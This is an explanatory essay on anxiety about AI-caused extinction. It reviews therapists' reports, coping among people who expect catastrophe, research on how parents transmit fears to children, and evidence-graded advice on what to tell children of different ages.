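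### What therapists said in 2026

Candice Thompson, a therapist in Silicon Valley, told the *New York Times* that clients' fears about AI had become a regular part of her working day by the autumn of 2026 (quoted in Coleman, 2026, *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat*). She had "never seen an existential threat like this" in her career, and said that clients who did not work in technology had the fear too. Another therapist, Mark Wilkes, called it "techistential dread", meaning the dizziness of not knowing whether a new technology will help people or threaten them. His term covers far more than fear of extinction, and two therapists' accounts can't show how common the fear is.

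Thriveworks' *Survey* (2026) reported that one in four Americans feel anxious about AI. The article describes people tired of AI-generated content and customer service chatbots, so much of this anxiety may be unrelated to extinction. Thriveworks' therapists recommend keeping a journal, challenging negative thoughts and focusing on human experiences. Thriveworks sells therapy, so it benefits when readers decide their worry needs attention.

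Some of the advice has evidence behind it. Zech and colleagues describe experiments in which people who wrote about past traumas later made fewer visits to a health centre than people who wrote about trivial topics. But those experiments measured health and did not test whether the memories became less upsetting. Greenberg thinks the exercise of challenging negative thoughts does little for someone who has already studied the arguments for months.

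A client's gratitude is also weak evidence that a treatment works. After disasters, counsellors have often held group sessions in which survivors describe what happened and how they felt. Most participants call these sessions useful, but a meta-analysis that Zech and colleagues quote found that the sessions did not reduce trauma symptoms and might worsen them.

### Living with a high p(doom)

Some people think catastrophe is very likely and still seem cheerful. In *Ozy in Asterisk on coping with AI doom*, Ozy Brennan introduces interviews with several of them for *Asterisk*, a magazine with ties to effective altruism. Matthew Gray, a board member of a nonprofit that supports people working on such risks, has multiple sclerosis. He isn't very worried about getting worse because he is fairly sure AI will kill him first. He considers ageing a terminal condition he was born with, and AI only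 the third on his list.

Brennan objected that someone who expects another 47 years would be very upset to learn that only five remained. The interviewees thought this naive, because a car crash, cancer or nuclear war could always have killed Brennan early, and everyone already lives with that. They agreed that AI makes the odds worse but did not think it creates a new kind of problem. This is the kind of reframing Nils and Rimé studied, except that the interviewees did it for themselves and did not have to stop believing in the danger. The same remark might sound heartless coming from a healthy brother.

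Other interviewees cope in simpler ways. Duncan Sabien would rather die having had fun on a trampoline than having cried to the "Moonlight Sonata". Ben Woden wants to die fighting, so he is carrying on as operations manager at a fellowship programme for AI researchers. Duleba enjoys hot showers and escape rooms, and is less careful with money than before.

A hostile blog post, *the cozy catastrophists of cosplay doomerism*, says these people are performing a fear they don't really feel. Its example of real fear of AI is residents who turn up at town meetings to stop a data centre. One of Brennan's readers had a milder form of this doubt, because holidays and childcare seem rather ordinary for people who expect the world to end. But people with a fatal illness also go on holiday and look after their children, and nobody concludes that they doubt the diagnosis. A relative who sees someone enjoying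 life can't conclude from that alone that they were never serious about AI.

Brennan looked for calm people, so the interviews show that calm is possible but not that it is common. Several interviewees also work on the problem for a living. Another reader had always taken comfort in the thought of being remembered for their work. Extinction would leave nobody to remember it, so that reader couldn't share the interviewees' attitude.

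### When the fear needs professional help

A doctor or therapist can treat the effects of someone's fear without deciding whether the fear is justified. Denson and colleagues measured mental health with a questionnaire about how often in the past week a person felt close to panic, found it hard to wind down, or struggled to find the initiative to do things. Someone could give the same answers whether they were worried about AI, a debt or a tumour.

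It is time to suggest help when the fear has disrupted sleep, meals, work or childcare for more than a couple of weeks, or when someone drinks to get through the evening or can't stop checking the news. Another warning sign is a drastic decision, such as emptying a pension or abandoning medical treatment because the future no longer seems to matter. *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, written for people who already expect the worst from AI, repeats its author's earlier advice not to act rashly.

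Anyone having thoughts of suicide needs help the same day, from a crisis line (988 in the United States) or the emergency services. A relative who suspects such thoughts should ask about them directly, because asking does not plant the idea. Someone who believes that an AI is sending them secret messages also needs a mental health assessment quickly. Believing that AI could cause human extinction is not by itself a symptom of mental illness, and several leading AI scientists believe it.

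A relative suggesting help should describe what they have seen at home. "You've been awake at three every night this month, and I'd like you to see someone about it" is easier to accept than "You need help with this AI thing", which makes giving up the belief a condition of getting support. The relative can also offer to find an appointment or go along.

Before the first session, the client can ask how the therapist works with fears that might be reasonable, such as fear of war or a serious illness. The answer may help them avoid an experience like Bella's. If a therapist spends the session arguing about whether AI is dangerous, the client can try another therapist.

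## Can parents pass the fear on to their children?

Parents can make children afraid of specific things by talking about them. In experiments, children became more afraid of an unfamiliar animal after hearing that it was dangerous, and some were still wary of it six months later. In everyday life, anxious parents tend to have slightly more anxious children, and genes do not seem to be the main reason. There appears to be no research on whether children pick up a fear of AI extinction from their parents, so the evidence here comes from studies of general anxiety and of fears about animals, viruses and climate change.

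### How children acquire fears

Suppose three children are afraid of dogs. A dog bit one of them. Another has watched her mother cross the road whenever a dog comes near. The third has never had trouble with dogs, but his father keeps telling him that they bite. Psychologists call these three routes to fear direct experience, modelling and verbal threat information (being told that something is dangerous).

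Modelling starts early, with babies beginning to check how a parent reacts to new things between 10 and 14 months of age (Nimphy, Mitrou and colleagues, 2024, *The Role of Parental Verbal Threat Information in Children's Fear Acquisition*). Words matter more once a child can talk. The psychologist Stanley Rachman, who described these routes in the 1970s, thought that most everyday fears begin with what parents and other children say.

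No child has experienced AI extinction, so a child who fears it must have learned the fear from other people or the media. A mother might pass it on by going pale as she reads her phone at breakfast, or by telling her husband that they may not live to see the children grow up.

### Experiments with unfamiliar animals

Researchers often study how fears begin by telling children about animals they have never heard of, since the children have no opinion of them yet. In one experiment, children aged 6 to 8 or 12 to 13 heard threatening information, positive information or nothing about three such animals. The researchers asked the children what they thought of each animal and also used an indirect task designed to detect attitudes they might not report. On both measures, the children's attitudes shifted in line with what they had heard, and the changes lasted for up to six months. Children also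 avoided the animal with the frightening description. The younger children linked the animals with danger or safety more strongly in the indirect task, but age made almost no difference to reported fears or avoidance.

A frightening description can also make a later bad experience worse. In *The interaction of pathways to fear in childhood anxiety* (2007), children aged 6 to 8 heard threatening information about a new animal, had a simulated bad encounter with it, or both. The information and the encounter had about the same effect on how much children avoided the animal, but the two together had a much larger effect. By analogy, a child who has heard that AI might kill everyone could be more upset by a nasty chatbot reply than a child who hasn't, though nobody has tested this.

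Parents don't read from a script at home, so what they say in their own words matters. In *Mom told me scary things about this animal* (2010), Muris, van Zwol and colleagues gave the parents of 88 children aged 8 to 13 negative, positive or ambiguous information about an unknown animal. The parents then told their children what would happen in several imaginary meetings with it. Parents given negative information told more threatening stories than those given positive information, and their children became more afraid. When the information was ambiguous, anxious parents told more negative stories, which frightened their children more.

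The ambiguous version is the most relevant to AI. Experts disagree so widely about p(doom) that a parent has plenty of room for interpretation. Two parents could read the same article about Jacob Coxon's resignation and give their children very different accounts, and the more anxious parent might believe she had only repeated the news.

What children say about a fear does not always match what they do. Remmerswaal and Muris (2013) gave mothers information about real animals, which they passed on to their children without prompting. Children who had heard bad things did not clearly rate themselves as more afraid, but they were more reluctant to approach the animals. *The social learning of threat and safety in the family*, by Nimphy and colleagues, reports the opposite result. Parents told 68 children, aged five on average, either threatening or reassuring things about two strangers, whom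 the children then met. The children reported more fear after the threatening description, but the researchers found no reliable difference in their heart rate, their attention or how they behaved with the strangers. A child's answer to "Are you worried about what I said?" may therefore be a poor guide to how the child is coping.

### How strong the effect is

Nimphy and colleagues combined the results of 17 groups of children. In the ten experiments, children who heard a few sentences of threatening information from a parent were more afraid than the comparison group by 1.26 standard deviations, which is a very large effect. If fear ratings follow a bell curve, the average child who heard the threatening information was more afraid than about 90% of the comparison group.

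The experiments probably overstate how much fear parents pass on at home. Few parents are as blunt as an experimenter's script. Some experiments compared frightening information with reassuring information, so part of the difference may come from parents calming their children down. The two studies with the largest effects were also small. In one, 25 children were about to take a spelling test, and those whose parents acted anxious about it became more anxious themselves. Most of the researchers relied on children's own reports of fear.

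Seven other studies measured what parents had said in ordinary life, or observed them with their children without telling them what to say. The effect size in these studies was 0.70, which would make the average child of a parent who talked more about danger more fearful than roughly three-quarters of the others. But these studies can't show that the talk caused the fear, because a frightened child asks more questions, and a parent who answers them ends up talking more about the danger.

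Four of the seven studies were about swine flu or COVID-19, the closest cases to AI because a child can't see a virus either. All four found that children were more afraid when their parents had said more threatening things about the virus. In one American study of 283 children and teenagers, the link appeared only among the younger ones. Across all the research, however, age made no clear difference. Neither did how anxious the child or parent was to begin with, though only four studies had tested this. A calm parent with an easy-going child therefore can't assume that a frightening remark will do no harm.

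### Genes or upbringing?

Anxiety runs in families, but that alone doesn't show that anxious parents make their children anxious, because parents also pass on genes. Eley, McAdams and colleagues (2015), in *The Intergenerational Transmission of Anxiety*, separated the effect of parents' anxiety from that of shared genes by studying adult twins in Sweden who had children.

A girl whose mother has an identical twin shares about half her genes with her aunt, just as she does with her mother, but she lives only with her mother. If anxiety ran in families only because of genes, her anxiety would resemble her aunt's as closely as her mother's, but if living with an anxious person matters, it should resemble her mother's more.

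The researchers compared 385 families of identical twins with 486 families of fraternal twins, whose children share only about a quarter of their genes with their parent's twin. The children were 11 to 22 years old. Their anxiety correlated at 0.20 with their own parent's, 0.11 with that of a parent's identical twin and 0.02 with that of a parent's fraternal twin. A statistical model without a genetic route from parent to child fitted these results about as well as the full model, while a model without an environmental route fitted much worse.

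Genes may still play some part. The gap between 0.11 and 0.02 is consistent with a modest genetic effect, and Eley and colleagues say that a larger study might have confirmed one. "Environmental" also covers more than frightening talk. Anxious parents may control or criticise their children more, like the father on the FreeBSD forum who pressed his child to avoid any career a machine could do. An anxious teenager may also make the parents anxious. The study measured everyone at one time, so it can't show which came first. For that reason, Waite and Creswell (2015), in *The importance of the environment in the transmission of anxiety between parents*, concluded that therapists should not change their practice yet. They thought the result might still reassure parents who believe that their child has inherited anxiety and will be hard to treat.

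The overall link between parents' anxiety and children's emotional problems is also weak. *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Genetically Informed Research* (Ahmadzadeh, Schoeler and colleagues, 2021) combined six publications covering more than 12,700 families. After allowing for shared genes, the correlation was 0.13, with a plausible range of 0.04 to 0.21. A correlation of 0.13 accounts for less than 2% of the differences between children. The review found no clear effect of a mother's anxiety during pregnancy, which may comfort someone who is expecting a baby and worried about AI.

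It is hard to tell whether mothers or fathers matter more. *Intergenerational transmission of parental neuroticism to emotional problems in 8‐year‐old children* (Ask, Eilertsen and colleagues, 2021) studied 26,091 Norwegian children and their parents' neuroticism, the tendency to have strong negative emotions. Mothers' neuroticism correlated at 0.16 with children's anxiety, and almost none of that link was genetic. For fathers, the correlation was only 0.05, but the mothers had rated both themselves and the children. *Anxiety in the family*, a study of adoptive families, found that fathers' anxiety did predict children's anxiety when the researchers included the fathers' own ratings of the children. In both studies, a parent's apparent influence may depend partly on who filled in the questionnaire.

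The adoption study suggests that anxiety can also pass from child to parent. Children who were more anxious at seven had mothers who were more anxious a year later, and shared genes cannot explain the link because the children were adopted. A mother who blames herself for her son's fear of AI may have picked up some of her own fear from him.

Two other findings are mildly encouraging for a parent whose fear is recent. In *Mothers' symptoms of anxiety and depression and the development of child temperament*, Ahmadzadeh, Eilertsen and colleagues found that mothers with more symptoms had more emotional children in the first five years of life. But this seemed to reflect stable differences between families, and they found no substantial evidence that a child's temperament changed along with the mother's symptoms. *Sex-Specific Transmission of Anxiety Disorders From Parents to Offspring* found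 that children were less likely to have an anxiety disorder if they lived with a same-sex parent who didn't have one. A calm father may therefore give some protection to a son whose mother is frightened, although this study, like the Swedish one, measured families only once.

All of this research is about a general tendency to be anxious. Ozy Brennan's cheerful interviewees show that a person can be convinced that AI will probably kill everyone without being anxious in general. None of the studies measured how children are affected when a calm parent holds a frightening belief.

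### Worry about the climate

Worry about climate change is a better match in that respect, because it involves a specific belief about a danger to the whole world. The strongest-looking result comes from Greece, where *The ClimaQ Study* (Magklara, Kapsimalli and colleagues, 2025) recruited 186 parents of children aged 10 to 18 through Facebook and the messaging app Viber. Most were mothers, and 87% had a university education. The parents rated their own worry about the climate and their child's.

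A third of the parents said they worried very much, but parents said the same of only 7.5% of the children. In the table, a child is "often worried" if the parent chose either of the two highest ratings. The published percentages and odds ratios together imply these numbers.

| Parent's worry about the climate | Children | Often worried | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly little or less | 43 | 5 | 12% |
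| A lot | 81 | 31 | 38% |
| Very much | 62 | 36 | 58% |

Even among the most worried parents, then, about four in ten had a child who did not often worry.

After adjusting for other differences, such as the type of school and how much the family talked about the climate, Magklara and colleagues found an odds ratio of 7.80 between the top and bottom groups of parents. Odds are the number of children who worry divided by the number who don't, so this ratio does not mean that children of very worried parents were 7.8 times as likely to worry. Suppose 20% of children with unworried parents often worry. That is one worried child for every four others, or odds of 0.25. Multiplying by 7.80 gives odds of 1.95, which is a probability of about 66%. Starting from the 12% in the table, the same ratio gives a probability of about 50%.

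The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 1.71 to 35.62. In the example, the lower end would raise the share of worried children from 20% to about 30%, and the upper end would raise it to about 90%. The range is wide because the study was small. The researchers cite advice that this kind of analysis needs at least 500 people.

The bigger problem is that the same parent reported both their own worry and their child's. People who worry about something tend to notice the same worry in others, and a parent who never thinks about the climate may never have asked their child about it. The odds ratio would then be high even if the children of worried and unworried parents were equally worried.

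There is some sign that this happens. In *How children make sense of climate change*, Léger-Goodes, Malboeuf-Hurtubise and colleagues (2023) individually interviewed 15 children aged 8 to 12 in Quebec and gave their 12 parents a questionnaire. Every parent with a high worry score correctly thought their child was concerned about the climate. A few of the less worried parents thought their child was not concerned, but the child expressed worry in the interview. If those parents had filled in the Greek survey, it would have recorded both them and their children as calm, missing the children's worry.

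When the researchers compared the children's own words with their parents' scores, they saw no clear sign that parents had passed on their worry. Both low-worry and high-worry parents had some children who felt afraid, sad or angry and others who felt little. The study included only 12 families, all of whom cared about the environment, so it could easily have missed a real effect. Still, it suggests that the Greek result would have been smaller if the researchers there had asked the children.

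Parents and children can also have the same worries without one frightening the other. They see the same wildfires on the news and may share a tendency to worry. Children can change their parents' minds, too. Magklara and colleagues cite an American study in which pupils aged 10 to 14 helped make their parents more concerned about the climate.

In Greece, children who talked about the climate at home had about six times the odds of frequent worry. Talking may spread worry, or worried children may be more likely to raise the subject. Magklara and colleagues suggest that conversations about solutions may help children and frightening ones may make things worse, but they measured only how often families talked.

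Older research can't tell us whether parents pass the fear on. For their review, *Eco-anxiety in children*, Léger-Goodes, Malboeuf-Hurtubise and colleagues (2022) found 18 articles on children's distress over climate change. Two were newspaper stories, and none used statistics that could test whether a link was more than chance. The review does show that many children worry. In an Australian survey of 600 children aged 10 to 14, a quarter feared that the world would end before they grew up.

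### Would it be safer to hide the fear?

A parent who reads about these experiments may decide to say nothing. There is a reasonable case for that with a young child who has never asked about AI, because a child learns much less from a worried face than from a sentence about everyone dying. The experiments found that frightening words had large effects, while an earlier analysis by Nimphy's group found a smaller effect (0.39 standard deviations) when parents showed fear to infants without words. The comparison is rough, because the children differed in age and some of the experiments on words also had parents look anxious.

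But children can hear about the subject even if their parents never mention it. All 15 children in the Quebec study had heard about the climate at school, and only five mentioned their parents as a source. Some had also formed frightening ideas that no adult would have taught them. One ten-year-old thought that pollution would eventually melt the Earth, and another had heard from a friend that the sun would get bigger and move closer. A parent who never discusses the subject has no chance to correct such mistakes. Children could form at least as many mistaken ideas about AI, since they may already have seen killer robots in films and used a friendly chatbot on the family computer.

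Children hide their feelings too. One ten-year-old told the interviewer that she had felt really sad about the climate and thought she had kept it to herself. Children whose parents had missed their worry tended to mention only one way of coping, such as not thinking about it. Those whose parents knew often mentioned several, including talking to their parents. The parents' support may have helped, or children who cope well may already be more open with their parents. Either way, a parent who makes the subject unmentionable is less likely to find out that a child is frightened.

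One ten-year-old boy said it scared him to say that the Earth was going to burn, but talking about it with the interviewer made him feel better. Adults report something similar after sharing a bad experience.

Choosing not to bring up the subject of AI is also different from pretending to be fine when a child has asked what is wrong. Butler's experiments on hiding emotion involved only adults, and no parent in the studies of children described here was asked to hide a fear. The case against hiding fear from a child who has already noticed it is therefore plausible but indirect.

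### Why AI extinction may be different

A child who has heard that an animal is dangerous can eventually meet it and find that it doesn't bite, but nobody can test a fear of AI extinction this way. Years of pleasant conversations with a chatbot would not show that a future superintelligence was safe. The child also can't wait for the danger to pass, as children could with swine flu. A fear that wore off within months in an experiment might last longer when nothing contradicts it.

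It is also harder for a child to check what a parent says about AI extinction than about climate change. A ten-year-old who hears something alarming about the climate can ask a teacher, who will have lessons and a scientific consensus to draw on. The same teacher may never have thought about AI extinction. The child could then rely unusually heavily on the parent's opinion, particularly if the parent works in AI and the child assumes they would know.

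Nimphy and colleagues point out that parents who pass on a fear of real dangers help their children survive, because the children learn to avoid those dangers. A child who is afraid of snakes, for example, can stay out of long grass. But children can do nothing to avoid AI extinction, so fearing it will not make them any safer, even if the parent is right about the danger. This is the most important difference between warning a child about AI and warning an adult, who can at least vote, change jobs or give money.

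Children in Quebec who worried about the climate picked up litter, saved water and cycled to school, and most of them felt proud of it. These small actions will not stop global warming, but they gave the children a way to act on their concern. Children who worry about AI have no obvious equivalent.

Some children will be protected for a while because the idea means little to them. The children in Quebec who knew least about the climate often felt neutral about it, and a six-year-old may be similarly untroubled by superintelligence. That protection may weaken with age. In one study of children's reactions to news of the Iraq war, children were more afraid when the war seemed more real and serious to them, and older children were more afraid than younger ones. A teenager can follow the argument about AI better than a small child can, and may be more frightened by it for that reason.

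## What should children be told?

Nobody has tested a way of telling children about AI extinction risk. A few parents have described what they say, and researchers have studied how teenagers lived with the threat of nuclear war, how sick parents talk to their children about their illness, and how young people cope with climate change. This evidence gives parents more reason to answer a child's questions honestly than to raise the subject with a child who has not asked.

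### What parents say they do

In the CNN report *Parents confront a new fear*, Shammas (2026) writes about Molly Kinder, a mother of three who once worked at the Brookings Institution and now runs an organisation concerned with AI's effects on jobs. In September 2026, while walking home from her children's school in Washington, Kinder came across AI insiders' warnings about extinction and stopped, a block from the door where she had just hugged her four-year-old goodbye. She knew far more about AI than most parents, but said she "immediately reacted to it as a mother".

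*Ebeveynler Yapay Zeka Korkusuyla Yüzleşiyor* (Kalaycı, 2026), a Turkish retelling of the CNN report, describes two more mothers. Liz Black, a writer who lives near Philadelphia, thought hard about climate change before she had her son, now three and a half, but she did not think about superintelligent computers. Now she is constantly afraid of them, and she feels that a small group of people is holding everyone hostage. A mother from North Carolina travelled to Washington to tell her representatives that she wanted AI development stopped. Kinder also wants to organise, and has suggested a group called Mothers Against Catastrophic Risk. Campaigning lets parents take their fear to adults who can act on it, but they still have to decide what to tell their children.

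Julia Wise's post *Raising children on the eve of AI* sums up what she tells her own children as "Not a lot". One daughter became interested in extinction when she learned about the dinosaurs, and used to check the window for asteroids. The family has occasionally talked about AI, and a little more about biological threats, but the children can't really grasp anything worse than the pandemic they lived through. Wise thinks they worry more about climate change and pandas losing their habitat because they have heard more about those from people outside the family. Her explanation is plausible, though she could be missing something, as some parents in the Quebec climate study did.

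Her older children have heard enough to discuss the worst case. When their parents asked, they said they were glad to be alive even if humans don't last much longer. Many adults would answer less calmly, though children may give the answer they think a parent hopes for.

Wise has changed the family's life only slightly. The children still go to the local public school, partly because the pandemic suggested that they would be no happier at home. She tries to fit in more travel, hugs and things they enjoy, in case life is short. She does not want to be a "crackpot" who fails to prepare them for a fairly normal future, and points out that many groups throughout history have wrongly expected the world to end. If she is wrong about AI, her children will have missed a few days of school. A new parent who replied to her saw a harder problem in how to protect a child's wellbeing while being honest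 that extinction may be close.

In *Jim VandeHei's note to his kids*, the chief executive of Axios tells his three children that AI will upend their work and lives within months. He lists jobs that he expects to become obsolete, urges them to use three chatbots every day, and tells each child which of their talents will still matter. Because the letter is about work, his children could act on it immediately. A letter about extinction written with the same certainty would frighten them and give them very little to do. VandeHei says twice that he doesn't want to frighten them, which suggests that he knew he might. He also tells them that no hero is coming and that they must be the hero, which is a lot to ask of a child even when the danger is unemployment rather than extinction.

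The reader's essay that Tangle published in November 2026 describes an adult's struggle with a similar sense of duty. In a London park, with children playing nearby, the writer puts away a phone full of warnings about AI and tries to ease a tight throat. The writer had accepted anxiety as part of staying informed, since everyone's life might be at stake. One person's experience can't show whether a childhood of warnings leads to this, but a child could easily learn the same rule at home, that taking a danger seriously requires feeling bad about it all the time.

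### Teenagers and nuclear war

During the Cold War, researchers in several countries found that many teenagers feared nuclear war, girls more than boys. They disagreed about whether the fear was harmful. Some found that more fearful teenagers tended to be more distressed, while the psychologist Barbara Tizard argued that worry about nuclear war could be linked to good mental health. Teenagers who worry about the world may be doing well enough to think about something beyond school. Most of this research measured fear and distress at the same time, so it could not show which came first.

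Poikolainen, Aalto-Setälä and colleagues (2004), in *Fear of nuclear war increases the risk of common mental disorders*, followed Finnish pupils aged 15 to 19 for five years. The pupils filled in a questionnaire in class during the six weeks before the Gulf War began in January 1991. They rated how often they had feared nuclear war in the past four weeks, on a six-point scale from "not at all" to "daily". In 1995 they answered questions about strain, sleep, anxiety and depression, and the researchers counted anyone who scored five or more as likely to have a common mental disorder. The researchers analysed the 626 people who had not used mental health services by 1991.

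| Fear of nuclear war in 1990–91 | People | Likely disorder in 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 262 | 24% |
| Less than once a week | 223 | 32% |
| Once a week or more | 141 | 42% |

Anxious teenagers fear many things, so some of this gap has nothing to do with nuclear war. After the researchers allowed for general anxiety and for immature ways of handling emotion, such as denial, teenagers who feared nuclear war every week still had about twice the odds of a disorder (odds ratio 2.01, plausible range 1.26 to 3.21). That would raise a 24% risk to about 39%. General anxiety was a much stronger predictor. A likely disorder later appeared in 13% of the least anxious teenagers and 51% of the most anxious. Poikolainen and colleagues accept that frequent fear may be a sign of vulnerability rather than a cause of illness. Either way, a parent has more reason for concern about a teenager who is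 frightened every week than about one who worries occasionally.

The study provides little evidence on whether talking at home helped. The researchers asked only whether pupils had someone to discuss personal problems with, and the answer made no detectable difference. The published figures imply that the true odds ratio could lie between about 0.5 and 2.5, so support might have halved the risk or had no effect. An earlier Finnish study found that teenagers learned about nuclear war mainly from the mass media, so parents who kept quiet did not keep the subject from them.

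Asking about nuclear war may itself have prompted some fear. A pupil who had barely thought about it could have remembered one bad evening and ticked "less than once a week". Such answers could inflate the number of fearful pupils, but they do not easily explain why those who reported weekly fear were worse off five years later. A parent who asks "Are you scared that AI will kill everyone?" also risks prompting fear. Asking "Is anything worrying you?" lets the child bring up AI without the parent suggesting it.

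The comparison between nuclear weapons and AI has limits. In 1990, people knew that nuclear weapons existed, and a parent could truthfully say that no country had used one in war since 1945. Parents can't point to a similar record for superintelligence. AI is also more present in children's daily lives. A teenager may read that AI could kill everyone and then need a chatbot for a history essay.

### When a parent is seriously ill

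Parents with cancer or HIV also have to decide whether to tell their children something terrible. *Communication with children and adolescents about the diagnosis of a life-threatening condition* (Dalton, Rapa and colleagues, 2019), a *Lancet* review of 77 articles, found that children often know something is seriously wrong and want honest information. Many of the studies linked openness to benefits such as lower anxiety, though not for every child.

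Children who are told nothing can imagine something worse than the truth. The University of Oxford's *Urgent need for guidelines to communicate with children about life threatening conditions* describes how even young children notice changes at home and come up with their own explanations, sometimes deciding that they are responsible. In a Ugandan study, teenagers who did not know that a parent had died of AIDS blamed the death on a treatable illness or a spiritual cause.

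The best test is a trial in rural South Africa that covered 464 children, described in The Communication Initiative's summary of the review. Researchers randomly assigned mothers with HIV who had uninfected children aged 6 to 10 to receive either home visits or clinic counselling. The home-visit group received six visits from a counsellor, a picture of the body to help explain HIV, and advice on choosing other people the child could talk to about it. The clinic group had one counselling session. More mothers in the home-visit group told their children they had HIV, and these mothers also got on better with their children and made more plans for the children's care. But the mental health of mothers and children was no better or worse than in the clinic group.

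A later analysis found better mental health in families where the mother had told the child, regardless of which help she had received. This is weaker evidence, because mothers may have been more willing to tell a child who was already coping well. The trial suggests that, with careful preparation, parents can tell quite young children about a frightening illness without doing obvious harm, but it does not show that telling them makes them less anxious.

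Many children want more information than they get. *Children and adolescents' preferences for support when living with a dying parent* describes a Swedish survey of 48 children aged 7 to 19. The children wanted to know more about the illness, and many had no relative they could talk to about their feelings. For *Parental Life-Limiting Illness*, Fearnley and Boland (2019) interviewed seven bereaved young people and 16 professionals, and concluded that children need open and clear explanations suited to their age.

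Others want a say in how much they hear. According to *A Qualitative Systematic Review About Children's Everyday Lives*, several teenagers with a dying parent thought carefully about how much they were ready to know. In *Parental cancer*, a study of people who were teenagers when a parent had cancer, most felt they had been told enough at the time. One young woman whose parent died said she had missed a lot of information, but wasn't sure she had wanted it.

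Children also protect their parents. Some children with ill parents kept quiet to avoid upsetting or burdening them, and teenagers judged a parent's mood before deciding whether to ask anything. A frightened parent can therefore wrongly assume that a quiet child isn't worried.

The case for telling children about AI extinction is weaker than the case for telling them about a parent's illness. A diagnosed illness will certainly affect the family, and the child will see the hospital visits, the tiredness and perhaps the hair loss. An explanation helps the child understand these changes and prepare for what comes next. AI extinction is disputed, has no date, and changes nothing at home that a child could notice except the parents' behaviour, so a six-year-old whose parents seem cheerful has seen nothing that needs explaining.

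A child who has seen a parent crying over news about AI might think that the parents are divorcing or that a bad school report caused it. A parent can truthfully say, "I read something about computers that worried me. It wasn't anything you did." This corrects the child's most likely mistake without mentioning that everyone could die. Parents with HIV were afraid of blurting out their diagnosis in a moment of stress, and a parent who is frightened of AI could blurt out that fear. Deciding on a sentence or two beforehand makes this less likely.

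### How young people cope with climate change

Maria Ojala, a Swedish psychologist, has studied how young people cope with a global problem they cannot solve themselves. She distinguishes between doing something about the problem, playing it down, and "meaning-focused coping", in which a person accepts that the problem is serious but finds reasons for hope. The questionnaire used in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of a Creative Arts and Philosophical Inquiry Intervention*, a trial with schoolchildren, includes examples of such coping.

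| Way of coping | Statement on the questionnaire |
|---|---|
| Acting on the problem | "I think about what I myself can do to help climate change" |
| Playing it down | "Nothing serious will happen during my lifetime because of climate change" |
| Finding meaning and hope | "I have faith in humanity; we can fix climate change" |

*Coping with Climate Change among Adolescents* (Ojala, 2013) surveyed 321 Swedish teenagers and compared them with 12-year-olds from an earlier study. In both groups, those who acted on climate change or found reasons for hope felt more able to make a difference and did more for the environment, while those who played the problem down did less. *Young People's Coping Strategies Concerning Climate Change* (Ojala and Bengtsson, 2019) found the same pattern for environmental behaviour among 705 older teenagers. The study also covered how they talked with parents and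 friends about society's problems.

How adults respond seems to matter. Young people who play down climate change tend to think that parents and teachers don't take their negative feelings seriously, while those who find reasons for hope tend to think that adults do. But these surveys can't show that a parent's response changes how a child copes, since a teenager who plays down climate change may show adults few feelings to take seriously. Ojala's clearest results also concern environmental behaviour, which is less relevant to AI.

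Parents do not need to remove every trace of a child's worry. Child and Family Blog, which summarises Ojala's research for parents, notes that worry about the climate does not reliably predict low wellbeing. This need not conflict with the Finnish results, where the clear increase in risk was among teenagers who were afraid at least once a week.

Finding reasons for hope often involves trusting other people. NAAEE's *Children's Strategies for Coping with Climate Change Affects Engagement and Emotions* gives trust in scientists, teachers and politicians as an example, which supports telling a child that adults are working on AI safety. *From anxiety to coping*, a study of drawings by children aged 10 to 12, is a reason for caution. About 10% of its climate drawings included a solution, usually one that politicians, drivers or factory owners would have to carry out, and these drawings suggested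 urgency and frustration. The children had drawn what other people ought to do, which is different from trusting that someone is doing it. A parent can help by naming real work, such as researchers testing AI systems before companies release them, without pretending that the work is finished.

### Advice and the evidence for it

In the table, "tested" means researchers compared the approach with an alternative in an experiment on a fear other than AI extinction. "Inferred" means the advice follows from research on something similar, and "opinion" means it rests on the judgement of parents or professionals. Even the advice on sharing bad medical news is partly opinion, since Dalton and colleagues drew up their principles at an expert workshop because no research-based guidelines existed.

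| Advice | Basis |
|---|---|
| Stay calm, and leave out vivid descriptions of how people might die | Tested, with fears of animals and of a spelling test |
| Ask what the child has heard before explaining anything | Opinion, from guidance on serious illness |
| Answer the question the child asked, then stop | Opinion |
| Don't volunteer dates or probabilities | Inferred, from how easily adults misread them |
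| Say that adults disagree and that some are working to make AI safe | Inferred, from Ojala's surveys |
| If the child has noticed that a parent is upset, explain briefly and say that it isn't the child's fault | Inferred, from families with an ill parent |
| Don't use the child as a confidant | Inferred, from children who hide their feelings to protect a parent |
| Keep school, friendships and plans going | Opinion |

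A seven-year-old who hears "within ten years" can work out that this means before her eighteenth birthday, and may start counting the years. She has no way to know that the prediction might be badly wrong. Giving her a probability is no better, since even experts are guessing.

A parent who thinks extinction is likely may feel that telling a child "adults disagree" is evasive. The statement is true, but it would be misleading if the parent used it to suggest that they weren't worried. A parent can leave their own view out of an answer to a young child. But if the child asks directly whether the parent is worried, a false "no" could reduce the child's trust when the truth comes out, so a mild, honest answer is arguably better.

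### Young children

Parents have little reason to bring up AI extinction with children up to the age of about seven (inferred). A child that young can't do anything about it and may never have thought of it. If a child asks "Will robots take over?", the question may only be about a cartoon. One parent whose children have not asked guesses that young children mind most about their own death and being separated from the people they love, and that the death of everybody else adds little. If that is right, children need to hear who is looking after them more than they need to hear how AI works (opinion).

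Here is an invented answer for a seven-year-old who has come home and asked whether robots are going to kill everyone:

> "That sounds like a scary thing to hear. Who told you? Some people do worry that very clever computers could hurt people one day. Other people think that won't happen. Nobody knows for sure, but there are grown-ups whose job is to make computers safe. It isn't a job for children. You're safe at home with me tonight, and you can ask me about it again whenever you like. Do you want to finish your drawing?"

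The answer does not promise that nothing bad will ever happen, because the parent can't know that. It also leaves out dates, numbers and any description of how anyone would die. The parent would pause after "Who told you?" and might not need the rest. If the child asks "Are you scared?", the parent could say, "Sometimes I worry about it a bit, and then I talk to another grown-up."

### Older children

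Children between about eight and twelve hear more from friends, videos and school, so a parent can occasionally ask what they have heard about AI (opinion). Children's Mercy (2026), an American children's hospital, advises parents to keep the conversation open, stay calm, think out loud, and discuss both the benefits and the limits of AI. ParentMap carries similar advice from a psychologist who worries about extinction herself but tells parents to focus on how their children use chatbots. Many children probably need to talk about chatbots before they talk about extinction, since a chatbot's bad advice can affect them now.

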